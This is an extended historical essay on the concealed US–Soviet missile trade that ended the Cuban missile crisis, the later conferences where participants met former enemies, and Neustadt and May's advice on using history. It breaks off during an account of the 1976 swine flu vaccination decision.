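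On the morning of Saturday 27 October, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most of ExComm opposed a trade, but according to Morgan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023), Kennedy kept returning to the idea. That evening he called a few advisers into his office. They agreed that his brother should privately assure the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would be removed, and that no one else should know.

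Dobrynin cabled Moscow that night, and the National Security Archive reprints his report. Robert Kennedy told him that the generals were pressing the president to return fire, and that bombing the missile sites could start a war that would kill millions of Americans and Russians. He offered a pledge not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the president saw no great difficulty there, but would need four or five months and could say nothing in public. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, calling this "a request, and not an ultimatum".

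Robert Kennedy takes a harder line in his published memoir. He warns Dobrynin that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them", and says there could be no quid pro quo over Turkey, although the Jupiters would soon be gone anyway. In both accounts he promises that the Jupiters would go, but the accounts differ on whether the promise was part of a bargain.

The events of the next few days support Dobrynin's version. On 29 October he delivered a letter in which Khrushchev put the arrangement on Turkey in writing, and Robert Kennedy returned it on the 30th. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports that Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" but explained that such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". He asked the Soviets to trust an oral promise, and reminded them that his brother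 had kept an earlier one about withdrawing American troops from Thailand. Kennedy would have had less to fear from a letter if he had only been describing existing plans.

The last Jupiter missile in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti, 2023) describes how the Americans won over the Turkish military with early delivery of fighter-bombers, more military aid and a port visit by a submarine carrying Polaris nuclear missiles. McNamara put the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why. McNaughton later said the operation had nothing to do with the Cuban settlement.

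### "Eyeball to eyeball"

Kennedy began misleading people within hours of Khrushchev's announcement. He telephoned the three living former presidents, and his taping system recorded the calls. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he told Eisenhower that he could not get into a deal over Turkey, told Truman "We rejected that", and told Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to their more reasonable position. The State Department told its ambassadors to deny any deal. In 1963, McNamara told a House committee that there had been "absolutely no deal".

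The best-known version of the crisis appeared in a 1962 Saturday Evening Post article by Stewart Alsop and Kennedy's close friend Charles Bartlett. It opened with a remark attributed to Dean Rusk: "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." It named nine men, including the president, who had made "the live-or-die decisions". Kennedy had not told three of them, Maxwell Taylor, Douglas Dillon and John McCone, about the trade.

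The showdown at sea that Rusk was referring to never took place. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports from American and Soviet records that Khrushchev had turned his missile ships around more than 24 hours earlier.

The article also quoted an unnamed official as saying that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, "wanted a Munich." There was some truth in this. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) shows that on 17 October Stevenson urged Kennedy to make clear, before attacking, that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. Three days later he suggested giving up Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba, which Kennedy never offered. But the article attacked Stevenson for wanting to trade bases and didn't mention that Kennedy had since agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey.

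Kennedy was involved in this attack, though accounts differ on how much. The historian Gregg Herken writes that Kennedy pencilled the Munich line into a draft himself. According to Kornbluh, Alsop wrote in his memoirs that Kennedy left the line in and cut a paragraph favourable to Stevenson. Bartlett recalled showing Kennedy the passage before publication. Nobody can check the draft, because Alsop sent it back to Kennedy and later wrote that it had been "reduced to ashes". All three accounts are hard to reconcile with Kennedy's letter to Stevenson of 5 December, in which he said he had not talked to any newspapermen about the crisis.

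Kennedy thus let Munich be used as an argument against much the same policy he had secretly followed. Readers could conclude from the article that an opponent backs down when a president stands firm, and that trading missiles would have been appeasement.

### What Sorensen cut

Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, appeared in 1969, a year after his assassination. Theodore Sorensen, who had been President Kennedy's speechwriter, edited it. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, after prodding from Dobrynin, Sorensen admitted that the diary behind the book had been "very explicit" that the missiles in Turkey were part of the deal, and that he had cut this from the book. He explained that the trade was still secret when he edited it, even on the American side.

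The memoirs got more than the trade wrong. Sheldon Stern, the historian at the Kennedy Library from 1977 to 2000, has spent years correcting them against the White House tapes. Dobbs notes that on the first day of the crisis, Robert Kennedy was a leading advocate of invading Cuba and wondered aloud about staging an incident as a pretext, although early accounts portrayed him as a dove from the start.

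*Thirteen Days* credits Robert Kennedy with the idea of answering Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October and ignoring his later public demand about the missiles in Turkey. A History News Network article lists several other advisers whom participants and scholars have credited with the idea. Whoever thought of it, the story is misleading because the president ignored the demand only in public.

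These errors have lasted. Stern complains in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* that even Caro, the leading biographer of Lyndon Johnson, repeated myths about the crisis that the tapes had already disproved.

### When did the secret come out?

The secret came out in stages:

- **1969 to 1971:** Even after Sorensen's cuts, *Thirteen Days* said that the Jupiters would go soon after the crisis. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, a former Turkish president, told his parliament that the Americans had made a deal. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, inferred one from the memoir in 1971.
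- **1974:** The second volume of Khrushchev's memoirs stated flatly that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal.
- **1978:** Arthur Schlesinger, another former aide, quoted Robert Kennedy's own memorandum of the meeting in a biography.
- **1980:** Bernstein concluded that Kennedy had privately made a "hedged promise" to withdraw the Jupiters.
- **September 1982:** Six former advisers disclosed the private assurance in Time but denied that it was a deal.
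- **1987:** The Kennedy Library began releasing transcripts of the tapes, which showed the president weighing a trade.
- **1988:** McGeorge Bundy described the secret message in his book *Danger and Survival* and wrote of the advisers, "We denied in every forum that there was any deal."
- **1989:** Sorensen made his admission in Moscow.
- **1994 and 1995:** Scholars gained access to Dobrynin's two cables, by the dates in Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be*.

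Historians disagree about when the secret came out. Bernstein (2012), in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, says the deal stayed secret for about 25 years. The National Security Archive dates the first authoritative American admission to Sorensen in 1989, yet its 2022 article says that Bundy revealed the cover-up in 1988. Kornbluh says Dobrynin shared his cable in Moscow in 1989, while Blanton says it became public in 1994. An attentive reader could have suspected a trade by 1971 and known about the promise by 1978, but the men who had kept the secret did not accept the word "deal" until the end of the 1980s.

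In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982), Rusk, McNamara and colleagues argue that Kennedy had already decided to remove the Jupiter missiles and merely let the Soviets know. Bundy led the drafting, according to *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas J. Schoenbaum* (1985). The advisers say that announcing the decision publicly would have made it look like a concession "granted in fear at the expense of an ally". But they also say the assurance would lapse if the Soviets treated it as part of a deal. That condition, and the fact that the assurance answered a Soviet demand, make it very close to a bargain.

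### What did Johnson know?

The American disclosures all came after Lyndon Johnson left office in January 1969. He had been vice-president and a member of ExComm, but Kennedy did not invite him to the small meeting on 27 October. In the History News Network's *What Did LBJ Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis?*, the historian Max Holland concludes from Johnson's secret recordings that Johnson never learned of the trade. The recordings contain only a few references to the crisis, so they are weak evidence by themselves. When a Washington Monthly writer asked McNamara whether he had told Johnson, McNamara said no.

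Johnson would probably have accepted the trade. The minutes for 27 October record him asking why the United States should not agree to the Soviet terms if it was prepared to give up the Jupiters anyway. He also said the missiles were "not worth a damn". But shortly afterwards he compared an outright trade to appeasement. Coleman notes in *LBJ, the ExComm, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Johnson rarely spoke at these meetings.

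Johnson therefore had the first-hand experience that Jervis thought so influential, but he did not know about the secret missile trade, which would have changed what that experience meant. Like other Americans, he would have believed that Khrushchev gave way to pressure and a promise not to invade Cuba. He did know that the meetings had been less orderly than the legend suggested. In a telephone call transcribed in History in Pieces, he reminded Bundy that Senator William Fulbright and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had favoured bombing Cuba.

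### From Cuba to Vietnam

Many officials concluded from the crisis that measured force, increased step by step, would persuade an opponent to yield. American bombing of North Vietnam in 1965 followed a similar pattern. Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara as secretary of defense, wrote in 1991 that the architects of the war had been "deeply influenced by the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis". He thought that after facing down Moscow, they could not believe a small country would hold out. The military historian Eliot Cohen, whose argument Dobbs largely accepts, describes the bombing as an attempt to signal to Hanoi, much as Kennedy had used the quarantine to signal to Khrushchev.

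Clifford knew these men well, which makes him the best witness for a connection. But he wrote more than twenty years later, and he had opposed the build-up in 1965, so he had some reason to stress its supporters' overconfidence.

It is harder to show that the secrecy was to blame. If ignorance of the trade had been the main cause, the men who knew about it should have been readier to compromise over Vietnam. Of those in Kennedy's office that evening, George Ball did argue for a compromise, but McNamara, Bundy and Rusk all supported sending more troops. These three may have come to believe their own public account, as Cohen suggests, or they may sincerely have thought that pressure was the main reason the Soviets withdrew their missiles from Cuba. McNaughton is better evidence for the secrecy argument. He supervised the removal of the Jupiters without learning that they were part of a trade,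 and later helped plan the bombing of North Vietnam.

We can only speculate about whether the truth would have changed Johnson's mind. Holland doubts it would have made a difference in February 1965, when Johnson felt the communist powers were testing him. He thinks it might have made Johnson more willing to seek a face-saving settlement by early 1966, once American power was plainly not having the expected effect. Bernstein raises the same possibility only as a question. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), by contrast, asserts that the myths "certainly helped trap Lyndon Johnson into Vietnam". None of these writers cites a document in which Johnson rejects a compromise because of what he believed about Cuba.

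Johnson had other reasons to fight, including the Korean analogy and his plans at home. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, he believed Congress would have killed his social programme if he had backed away from Vietnam in 1965. The false story may have strengthened that fear. As the Washington Monthly writer points out, even if Johnson had known the truth, the public did not, and voters who thought Kennedy had won by refusing to bargain might have been less forgiving of a president who bargained. This is plausible, but establishing it would take evidence of how voters viewed both crises.

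The public version misled people outside the United States as well. Blanton reports that hardliners in Hanoi saw the outcome in Cuba as a sign of Soviet weakness and decided to step up the war in the South. If so, the same crisis that gave Americans confidence convinced some of their future opponents to rely less on Soviet caution and more on fighting.

### Iraq and Ukraine

Secrecy cannot explain later misuse of the crisis in the same way. In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush gave a speech in Cincinnati that praised Kennedy for being willing to use force against a nuclear danger. He quoted Kennedy's televised warning that a country can be in the greatest peril before nuclear weapons are actually fired. Bush did not mention the missile trade or the fact that Kennedy had resisted his advisers' calls for an air strike, though both had been public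 knowledge for years.

Dobbs thinks Bush used history to build political support for war, but he does not show that the missile crisis influenced Bush's private reasoning. He also thinks American leaders applied the wrong lessons from the crisis to both Vietnam and Iraq. Johnson lacked the facts about how the crisis ended, while Bush chose among public facts.

Even people who knew the full story kept telling it the old way. That same month, in his opening remarks at a forum, Sorensen said that the United States had "prevailed" and that superior leadership was clearly the reason (JFK Library, 2002). He also credited Khrushchev with statesmanship, but described the Soviet withdrawal as the end of a failed gamble.

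President Joe Biden used the comparison differently in October 2022, when he called Russia's threats to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine the first direct threat of nuclear use since the Cuban missile crisis. He was comparing levels of danger rather than arguing about how to make an opponent yield, so his remark does not depend on the false account of how the crisis ended.

### Did firmness matter after all?

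Kennedy's threats may still have helped, even though he also made a secret trade. Khrushchev turned his missile ships around soon after the speech announcing the quarantine, before anyone had offered him a concession. In his letter of 26 October, he implied that a promise not to invade Cuba would be enough. According to Morgan, he added the demand to remove the Jupiters only after reading a newspaper column in which Walter Lippmann suggested a swap. He might therefore have settled for less than he got. By the 28th he was also alarmed that his own officers had shot down an American plane without permission.

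Pressure and concessions together ended the crisis, so it is difficult to say how much either achieved. Bernstein describes Robert Kennedy's message as both a loose promise and a "virtual ultimatum". In a passage that the National Security Archive reprints, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue that this combination succeeded where threats alone might have failed, because it gave Khrushchev a reason to withdraw and made doing so less humiliating. Someone who knew only about the promise could also wrongly conclude that Khrushchev would have withdrawn from Cuba without a blockade or the threat of invasion.

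Kennedy also had real reasons for secrecy. Several advisers thought that abandoning an ally under pressure would badly damage NATO, and congressional elections were less than two weeks away. If he had insisted on a public debate about the trade, he might have run out of time to make it. But Bernstein doubts that a public trade would have wrecked the alliance. He thinks West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands would have disliked it, while Canada, Norway, Denmark, Italy, Belgium and Greece would probably have welcomed it.

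Kennedy himself may have been willing to accept a public trade. In a letter that Bundy read to a conference in 1987, Rusk revealed a fallback plan. If the private offer failed, Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, would be ready to ask the UN secretary-general to propose the trade publicly, and Kennedy could then accept it. The main evidence for this plan is Rusk's recollection 25 years later, and nobody knows whether Kennedy would have gone through with it.

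The case for secrecy is strongest for the days when war was possible and the months before the Jupiters came down, and much weaker for keeping the truth from Johnson, the next president. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy all stayed on to advise him about Vietnam, but Bundy wrote in 1988 that, as far as he knew, none of the nine men in Kennedy's office that evening had ever told anyone else.

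## What did participants learn when they met their former enemies?

Kennedy's inner circle was mistaken about much of what it faced in October 1962. According to Kornbluh, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, the CIA estimated that there were 8,000 Soviet troops and technicians in Cuba when there were about 42,000. The White House also did not know that the Soviets had brought nuclear weapons to use against an invading army. Several of Kennedy's advisers learned these things decades later from men who had been on the other side, at a series of conferences that began in 1987.

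### How the conferences worked

James Blight, a psychologist, took up security studies at Harvard in the early 1980s because he feared that President Ronald Reagan might start a nuclear war. He and his wife, janet Lang, developed a method called critical oral history with David Welch and Bruce Allyn. UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War* describes how former decision-makers from every side of a crisis discuss it for several days with scholars who have studied it, using declassified documents. Nobody reads a prepared paper. The discussion continues over meals and drinks, and people sometimes shout or walk out.

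Documents, participants and scholars each make up for a weakness in the others. Documents record what officials wrote but seldom how frightened they were. Participants can describe the fear, but they forget things and protect their reputations, and scholars know the documents well enough to challenge them. Former opponents have to be present too, because an American official could only guess what Soviet leaders intended and needs them to correct him where he guessed wrong.

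In 1986 Blight looked through boxes of newly released papers and found Robert McNamara's notes of a White House briefing on 21 October 1962. A general had told Kennedy that even in the best conditions an air strike was unlikely to destroy all the known missiles in Cuba. Blanton says such papers led Blight to bring Kennedy's advisers together. Anyone who still thought a strike would have destroyed all the missiles now had to answer written evidence as well as his colleagues' objections.

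### From Florida to Moscow

Only Americans attended the first conference, in March 1987 at Hawk's Cay, a Florida resort. They heard Dean Rusk's letter about a fallback plan and found that some of them had been much more frightened than others. Blight, Welch and the political scientist Joseph Nye drew on the meeting for an article in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Macmillan, they argued that "owls", who worried about losing control of events, had prevailed over both hawks and doves. Welch recalled in UNH Magazine that the group also realised it needed to know what the other side had felt.

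Three Soviet participants came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, that October and disagreed about whether Khrushchev had sent the missiles mainly to defend Cuba or to improve the nuclear balance. None of them had helped make the decision. Sergo Mikoyan was the son of Khrushchev's deputy, and Fyodor Burlatsky and Georgy Shakhnazarov had been party officials. In *An International History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Gioe, Scott and Andrew note that the argument that defending Cuba was a principal motive still depends considerably on what former Soviet officials said long afterwards.

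Shakhnazarov brought in the Cubans. In *Fidel Castro, Glasnost, and the Caribbean Crisis* (1995), he recounts asking Castro in November 1987 whether Cuba would like to take part. Castro said it was a necessity, "but nobody has invited us". Castro sent a delegation to Moscow in January 1989, which surprised the Americans.

The Moscow conference included much more senior Soviet figures, among them Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister in 1962, and Anatoly Dobrynin, who got Theodore Sorensen to admit what he had cut from *Thirteen Days*. The Americans had to reconsider their own conduct too. Just before the meeting, the National Security Archive obtained the first secret files on Operation Mongoose, a covert American campaign against Castro's government. A July 1962 planning paper included the option of using "a provocation" and then overthrowing Castro by military force. American officials had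 long dismissed Cuban fears of invasion, but McNamara now admitted that he might well have shared them if he had been a Cuban leader.

*Fidel Castro was pushing for nuclear annihilation of the US*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that Sergei Khrushchev told McNamara and Allyn during a lunch break that Castro had wanted a nuclear strike on the United States. But Castro's message of 26 October 1962 was conditional, urging Nikita Khrushchev to strike if American forces invaded Cuba. The Cuban government published the message in November 1990, so the three delegations could discuss it when they met in Antigua two months later.

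By then Castro had already given his own version. In Shakhnazarov's notes of their 1987 conversation, Castro says he wrote to warn Khrushchev of an American first strike and to show that he was "not in an aggressive mood". His recommendation of a nuclear attack does not appear in the notes. Without the letter, scholars would have had to choose between Castro's memory and Sergei Khrushchev's.

### Havana in 1992

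Castro was due to attend only the opening and closing sessions of the January 1992 conference in Havana, but he stayed for all four days. The organisers had just obtained the secret letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Castro told the participants he had stayed up all night reading how the two men bargained over Cuba without him, and he then released papers of his own.

The most important news came from General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment. He mentioned in passing that the Soviet forces in Cuba had included tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use on a battlefield. McNamara thought something was wrong with the translation. Soviet documents later showed that Gribkov had understated the number. National Security Archive (2013) counts 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft.

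| | American belief in October 1962 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | 8,000 to 10,000 | 42,000 to 43,000 |
| Tactical nuclear warheads on the island | Probably none | 98 |
| Nuclear torpedoes on the four submarines sent to Cuba | None known | 4 |

At least some Americans had considered the possibility of tactical weapons, although UNH Magazine reports that it had never occurred to them. Blanton cites notes of a briefing on 26 October 1962 at which CIA director John McCone showed Kennedy a photograph of a Luna launcher and raised the possibility. But American planners discounted it, and analysts mistook the cruise missiles for ordinary coastal defences.

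The weapons also prolonged the crisis. The Soviets at first meant to leave them in Cuba and train Cubans to use them. Castro told his envoy at the United Nations that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons, which we should keep". Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, spent much of November in Havana and came to think that the Soviets could not control their ally. The warheads left on 1 December, more than a month after most of the world thought the danger had passed.

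### Could Soviet commanders have fired without Moscow?

Gribkov also said that Soviet commanders could have used the tactical weapons against an American landing without asking Moscow. Arthur Schlesinger, who was there, reported the claim in a magazine article that March. If it was true, an invasion could have become a nuclear war no matter how determined Khrushchev was to prevent one.

Mark Kramer, a scholar of the Soviet military who worked at the same university as Allyn, attacked the claim in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May. Gribkov had produced no documents to support it. Kramer had also listened to the Russian tapes of the conference, and he thought the Americans had misunderstood. He believed Gribkov had only described a command arrangement proposed earlier in 1962, and had said that warheads were 250 to 300 kilometres from where the troops would need them. It also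 seemed unlikely that Khrushchev, who had refused Castro's plea for a nuclear strike, would have let a general start a nuclear war.

Schlesinger answered with a document that Allyn had since found in Moscow. According to this later General Staff account, the commander in Cuba was allowed "as an exception, personally to take the decision" to use tactical weapons if he could not reach the defence ministry. Soviet planners expected the Americans to sink the ship that carried Soviet communications with Moscow, so this exception might soon have applied.

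The two sides continued the quarrel in 1993 in a bulletin edited by the historian James Hershberg. Hershberg (1993), in *CWIHP Bulletin No. 3 (Fall 1993)*, printed Kramer's article alongside a reply by Blight, Allyn and Welch, who asked in their title how there could be revisionism "in the absence of orthodoxy". More documents then came out, and most of them helped Kramer. In Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, he set out the following sequence:

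- On 8 September 1962 the General Staff drafted an order giving the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, authority to use tactical weapons if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it.
- On 22 and 25 October Malinovsky sent cables forbidding any use of nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval.
- On 26 October Pliev apparently asked permission to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare the tactical ones in case of invasion. Moscow refused. Pliev's request is not available, so Kramer inferred its contents from the reply and from what former officials said.

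Gribkov also revised his account. Gioe and colleagues report that he later said he had not felt free to say everything in Havana, including that Khrushchev had changed his mind and insisted on approving any use of nuclear weapons himself.

Those who still think the commanders had authority cite several Soviet veterans, who said that Malinovsky gave the commanders this authority orally before they left for Cuba. The National Security Archive adds that Moscow repeated its ban in the strictest terms on 27 October, which suggests it was worried that someone might fire. But Moscow may well have repeated the ban out of worry even if its officers already understood it.

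Kramer has the better case about formal authority during the crisis, but that only partly settles how great the danger was. He himself emphasised that the weapons had no electronic locks, and Pliev seems to have been willing to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* still says that an invasion would most likely have led to nuclear attacks on American forces. Accounts also conflict on how ready the weapons were. Nikolai Beloborodov, the officer in charge of the warheads, told Kramer in 1994 that no warheads left storage during the crisis. According to Kornbluh, Michael Dobbs later found that Soviet troops had moved nuclear cruise missiles into position near the American base at Guantánamo.

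### The submarine

Ten years later, in October 2002, Castro again received McNamara and other veterans in Havana. The main discovery concerned the submarine B-59, which American destroyers were trying to force to the surface on 27 October 1962. McNamara had assured Kennedy that the navy would use only small signalling charges, about as powerful as grenades.

John Peterson, who had served on one of the destroyers, said at the conference that frustrated sailors had put the grenades inside toilet-paper tubes. The cardboard kept the grenades from going off until they had sunk close to the submarine. Vadim Orlov, who had been aboard B-59, said the effect was like sitting in an oil drum while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. The crew had suffered great heat and could not reach Moscow. According to Orlov, the captain thought war had begun and ordered his men to arm the nuclear torpedo, but a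 fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

Peterson's evidence and Orlov's fit together well, and either alone would have been much less informative. American records could show where the destroyers went and when, but not what the captain said. For that, the story depends heavily on Orlov, who was speaking forty years later, after Arkhipov's death in 1998. In Kornbluh's milder version, the captain only considered whether to arm the torpedo. The captain's orders were uncertain too. Blanton says he was to use the torpedo if war broke out, while the historian Timothy Naftali told HistoryNet that the commanders had orders to defend their submarines but nobody had made clear how.

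### McNamara's change of mind

After the Cuban missile crisis, many Americans attributed its outcome to skill. Schlesinger called Kennedy's handling "brilliantly controlled" and "matchlessly calibrated". McNamara is often credited with saying that crisis management had replaced strategy, and the bombing of North Vietnam seemed to apply this idea.

McNamara had begun to doubt this before the first conference. When Blight met him in the mid-1980s, he was already arguing that governments should study how to prevent crises instead of how to manage them, and that they should get rid of nuclear weapons. The conferences gave him stronger reasons. In Moscow he concluded that he had failed to see the threat to Cuba as a Cuban would, and he came to regard empathy with an enemy as the most important protection against nuclear war. After Gribkov spoke in Havana, he said, "We're damned lucky to be here."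 He repeated both lessons in *The Fog of War*, a 2003 documentary about his life for which Blight and Lang were advisers.

In Robin Dillon's terms, he now saw the crisis as a vulnerable near miss rather than a resilient one. That was a reasonable response to learning about 98 warheads and a nuclear torpedo. The sociologist Glaeser supports part of this view, arguing that both leaders had trouble controlling their forces once they departed from peacetime routines, while each leader believed the other remained in control.

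Restraint on both sides also helped the world escape. Moscow repeatedly forbade its commanders to use nuclear weapons, and Kramer finds that these restrictions held. Kennedy resisted pressure to bomb or invade. Blanton's phrase "luck and restraint" therefore suits the evidence better than luck alone. The distinction matters because a leader who credited only luck would have no reason to copy the precautions that worked.

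### Can such testimony be trusted?

The historian Sheldon Stern accuses McNamara of using the conferences to remake his record. McNamara presented himself there as having been a steady opponent of military action, and Stern thinks the White House tapes contradict him. The tapes show that McNamara was cautious at some moments and not at others, though he later seems to have remembered the caution better. On the first day of the crisis, in a passage Kornbluh quotes, he worried about "what kind of a world we live in after we've struck Cuba", but on 27 October he told ExComm to prepare for an attack on Cuba that would almost certainly lead to an invasion.

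Stern therefore prefers the tapes. In an article for History News Network, he quotes another historian's view that no later oral history can match their immediacy. He is right about events the tapes cover, but they recorded only what Americans said in the White House, and nobody there knew about the torpedo on B-59.

Honest witnesses make mistakes too. Dobrynin once dated his meeting with Robert Kennedy to 26 October instead of the 27th. That would put the meeting before Khrushchev's public demand for the removal of the Jupiters and change the order of events in the final bargain. The participants also all knew that war had been avoided, so hindsight bias may have affected their memory of how likely it had been.

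The organisers and their guests had their own motives. Blight began this work because he feared nuclear war, and McNamara wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so both had reason to welcome alarming discoveries. Soviet veterans may have wanted to appear as Cuba's defenders, and one American journalist suspected that Gribkov had invented his story to please Castro. Bias of this kind can be caught only when someone can produce a document or knows enough to object. Scholars had much better American records than Soviet ones, so Soviet claims were harder to check, and in 1992 the press immediately reported Gribkov's claim about authority.

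### Hanoi, 1997

Blight and Lang applied the method to several other conflicts, and the Balsillie School of International Affairs, where they later worked, counts more than two dozen conferences. For the most ambitious, McNamara and other former officials travelled to Hanoi in June 1997 to ask whether the two governments had missed chances to avoid or end the Vietnam War.

McNamara believed that Americans had wrongly seen North Vietnam as an agent of Chinese and Soviet expansion, and that the Vietnamese had wrongly seen the Americans as new colonial rulers. Most of the Vietnamese agreed that the Americans had misjudged them, but not that they had misjudged the Americans. They said they had been fighting for independence and that any missed opportunities were American ones. Nguyen Co Thach, a former Vietnamese foreign minister, told McNamara that he must never have read a history book if he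 thought the Vietnamese were pawns of China.

Participants did make one discovery at the meeting much like those about Cuba. In February 1965, while McGeorge Bundy was visiting Saigon, communist forces attacked an American base at Pleiku and killed eight Americans. Johnson's advisers took the attack as a deliberate challenge from Hanoi, and Johnson ordered air strikes in return. In 1997 General Dang Vu Hiep said that local commanders had planned the attack without orders from Hanoi and not known that Bundy was in the country.

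If so, Washington saw a message where none was intended. But the general's account also cleared his own government of provoking the bombing, and no one at the meeting could check it against the orders because Vietnam's records on such decisions remained largely closed. Having won the war, Vietnam's government also had less reason than McNamara to look for its own mistakes. In Moscow in 1989, by contrast, all three countries could admit errors without calling a victory into question.

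### Did any of this reach leaders in office?

Nearly all the Americans at these conferences had left government long before. In October 2002 Sorensen, McNamara and Schlesinger were in Havana as George W. Bush prepared to invade Iraq. Bush had quoted Kennedy in Cincinnati, using a sentence that Sorensen had drafted. Sorensen objected that Kennedy had specifically ruled out a pre-emptive strike. Schlesinger told the *Washington Post* that as a history teacher he would have failed Bush. Their protest had no visible effect. They could correct Bush's history, but his case for war rested on the weapons he believed Iraq had.

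Castro was the only participant who had led his country in 1962 and still led it. He told Shakhnazarov in 1987 that he now thought Khrushchev's actions "risky, if not to say irresponsible". In Havana in 1992 he said that Cuba no longer supported revolution elsewhere in Latin America because "we are more mature". McNamara welcomed this as a change of heart. The academic Maurice Halperin replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Castro had simply run out of money after losing Soviet support. We can't tell from the change of policy alone which of them was right, as Levy warned about other governments.

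Shakhnazarov advised Mikhail Gorbachev, so he was better placed to pass on what he heard. But Gorbachev was seeking arms control agreements before the Soviets came to Cambridge, and Shakhnazarov does not connect the conferences with any decision in his account.

The clearest learning by people in power happened in Moscow soon after the crisis, because Soviet leaders had already read Castro's message and Pliev's request, which McNamara would hear about thirty years later. Kramer argues, with some caution because the key files remain closed, that the message and the request made Soviet leaders more determined to control nuclear weapons from Moscow. They refused to share authority over the weapons with their East European allies. In the later 1960s they began fitting electronic locks to their long-range missiles, and by the mid-1970s they had added locks to tactical weapons like those they had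 sent to Cuba without them.

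## Can leaders be taught to use history better?

Robert McNamara and his colleagues began to question their assumptions about Cuba some 25 years after acting on them. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked for Truman and advised Kennedy, and Ernest May wanted officials to question their assumptions before they acted. They taught a course on this at Harvard and turned it into a book in 1986.

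Neustadt and May, in *Thinking in Time*, estimate that serious discussions in government start at least nine times out of ten with the question of what to do. Officials usually skip the background. If they mention the past at all, they use an analogy, either to make something strange look familiar or to support what they already want. The book suggests steps to take first. *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's summary on the website Daily Kos, gives them in roughly this order:

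1. Ask "What's the story?" before "What's the problem?" Neustadt and May call this the Goldberg Rule.
2. Separate what is known, what is unclear and what people are presuming.
3. List the likenesses and differences for each analogy, and look for other cases.
4. Draw a timeline of the issue, and ask who, what, when and where before asking why.
5. Only then compare the options. For each presumption, ask what odds you would bet on it and what new fact would change your mind. They call the last of these Alexander's question.

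A timeline could have helped Jimmy Carter's White House in August 1979, when American intelligence reported a Soviet brigade in Cuba and some people in Washington wanted to break off arms control talks. The brigade had almost certainly been there since 1962. The New York Review of Books review of *Thinking in Time* points out that nobody in the White House asked when the brigade had arrived, although Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara could have told them.

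### The outbreak at Fort Dix

Alexander's question comes from an American vaccination programme of 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg studied it in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which they wrote for Joseph Califano, who became secretary of health, education and welfare soon after the programme collapsed.

In January 1976 many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey. One of them, Private David Lewis, left his sickbed for a five-mile night march on 4 February, collapsed and died. Most of the sick men had an ordinary strain of influenza, but a few, including Lewis, had a virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests showed this virus had spread among more than 200 recruits. The army estimated that as many as 500 had been exposed, according to the *Swine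 Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977*, an appendix to Neustadt and Fineberg's book. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) searched nationwide for other cases and found only a handful, nearly all in people who had been in contact with pigs.

The CDC's advisers on immunisation met in Atlanta on 10 March. According to *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter on the decision, none of them thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible. Most of them privately put it between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not argue over these figures at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone who might need it.

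Russell Alexander, a public health specialist from the University of Washington, wanted more evidence before anyone injected 200 million people. Harold Schmeck, a *New York Times* reporter at the meeting, remembered Alexander asking at what point, given the progress of the preparations and of the disease, they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. "He asked this seriously," Schmeck said. "It was not answered." David Sencer, the CDC director, chaired the meeting and did not pursue the point. He and his staff had discussed stockpiling the day before and rejected it.

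Three days later Sencer finished a memorandum that treated making the vaccine and using it as a single "go or no go" decision. The manufacturers had about two weeks to secure eggs for growing the virus. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that he wanted to vaccinate every American.

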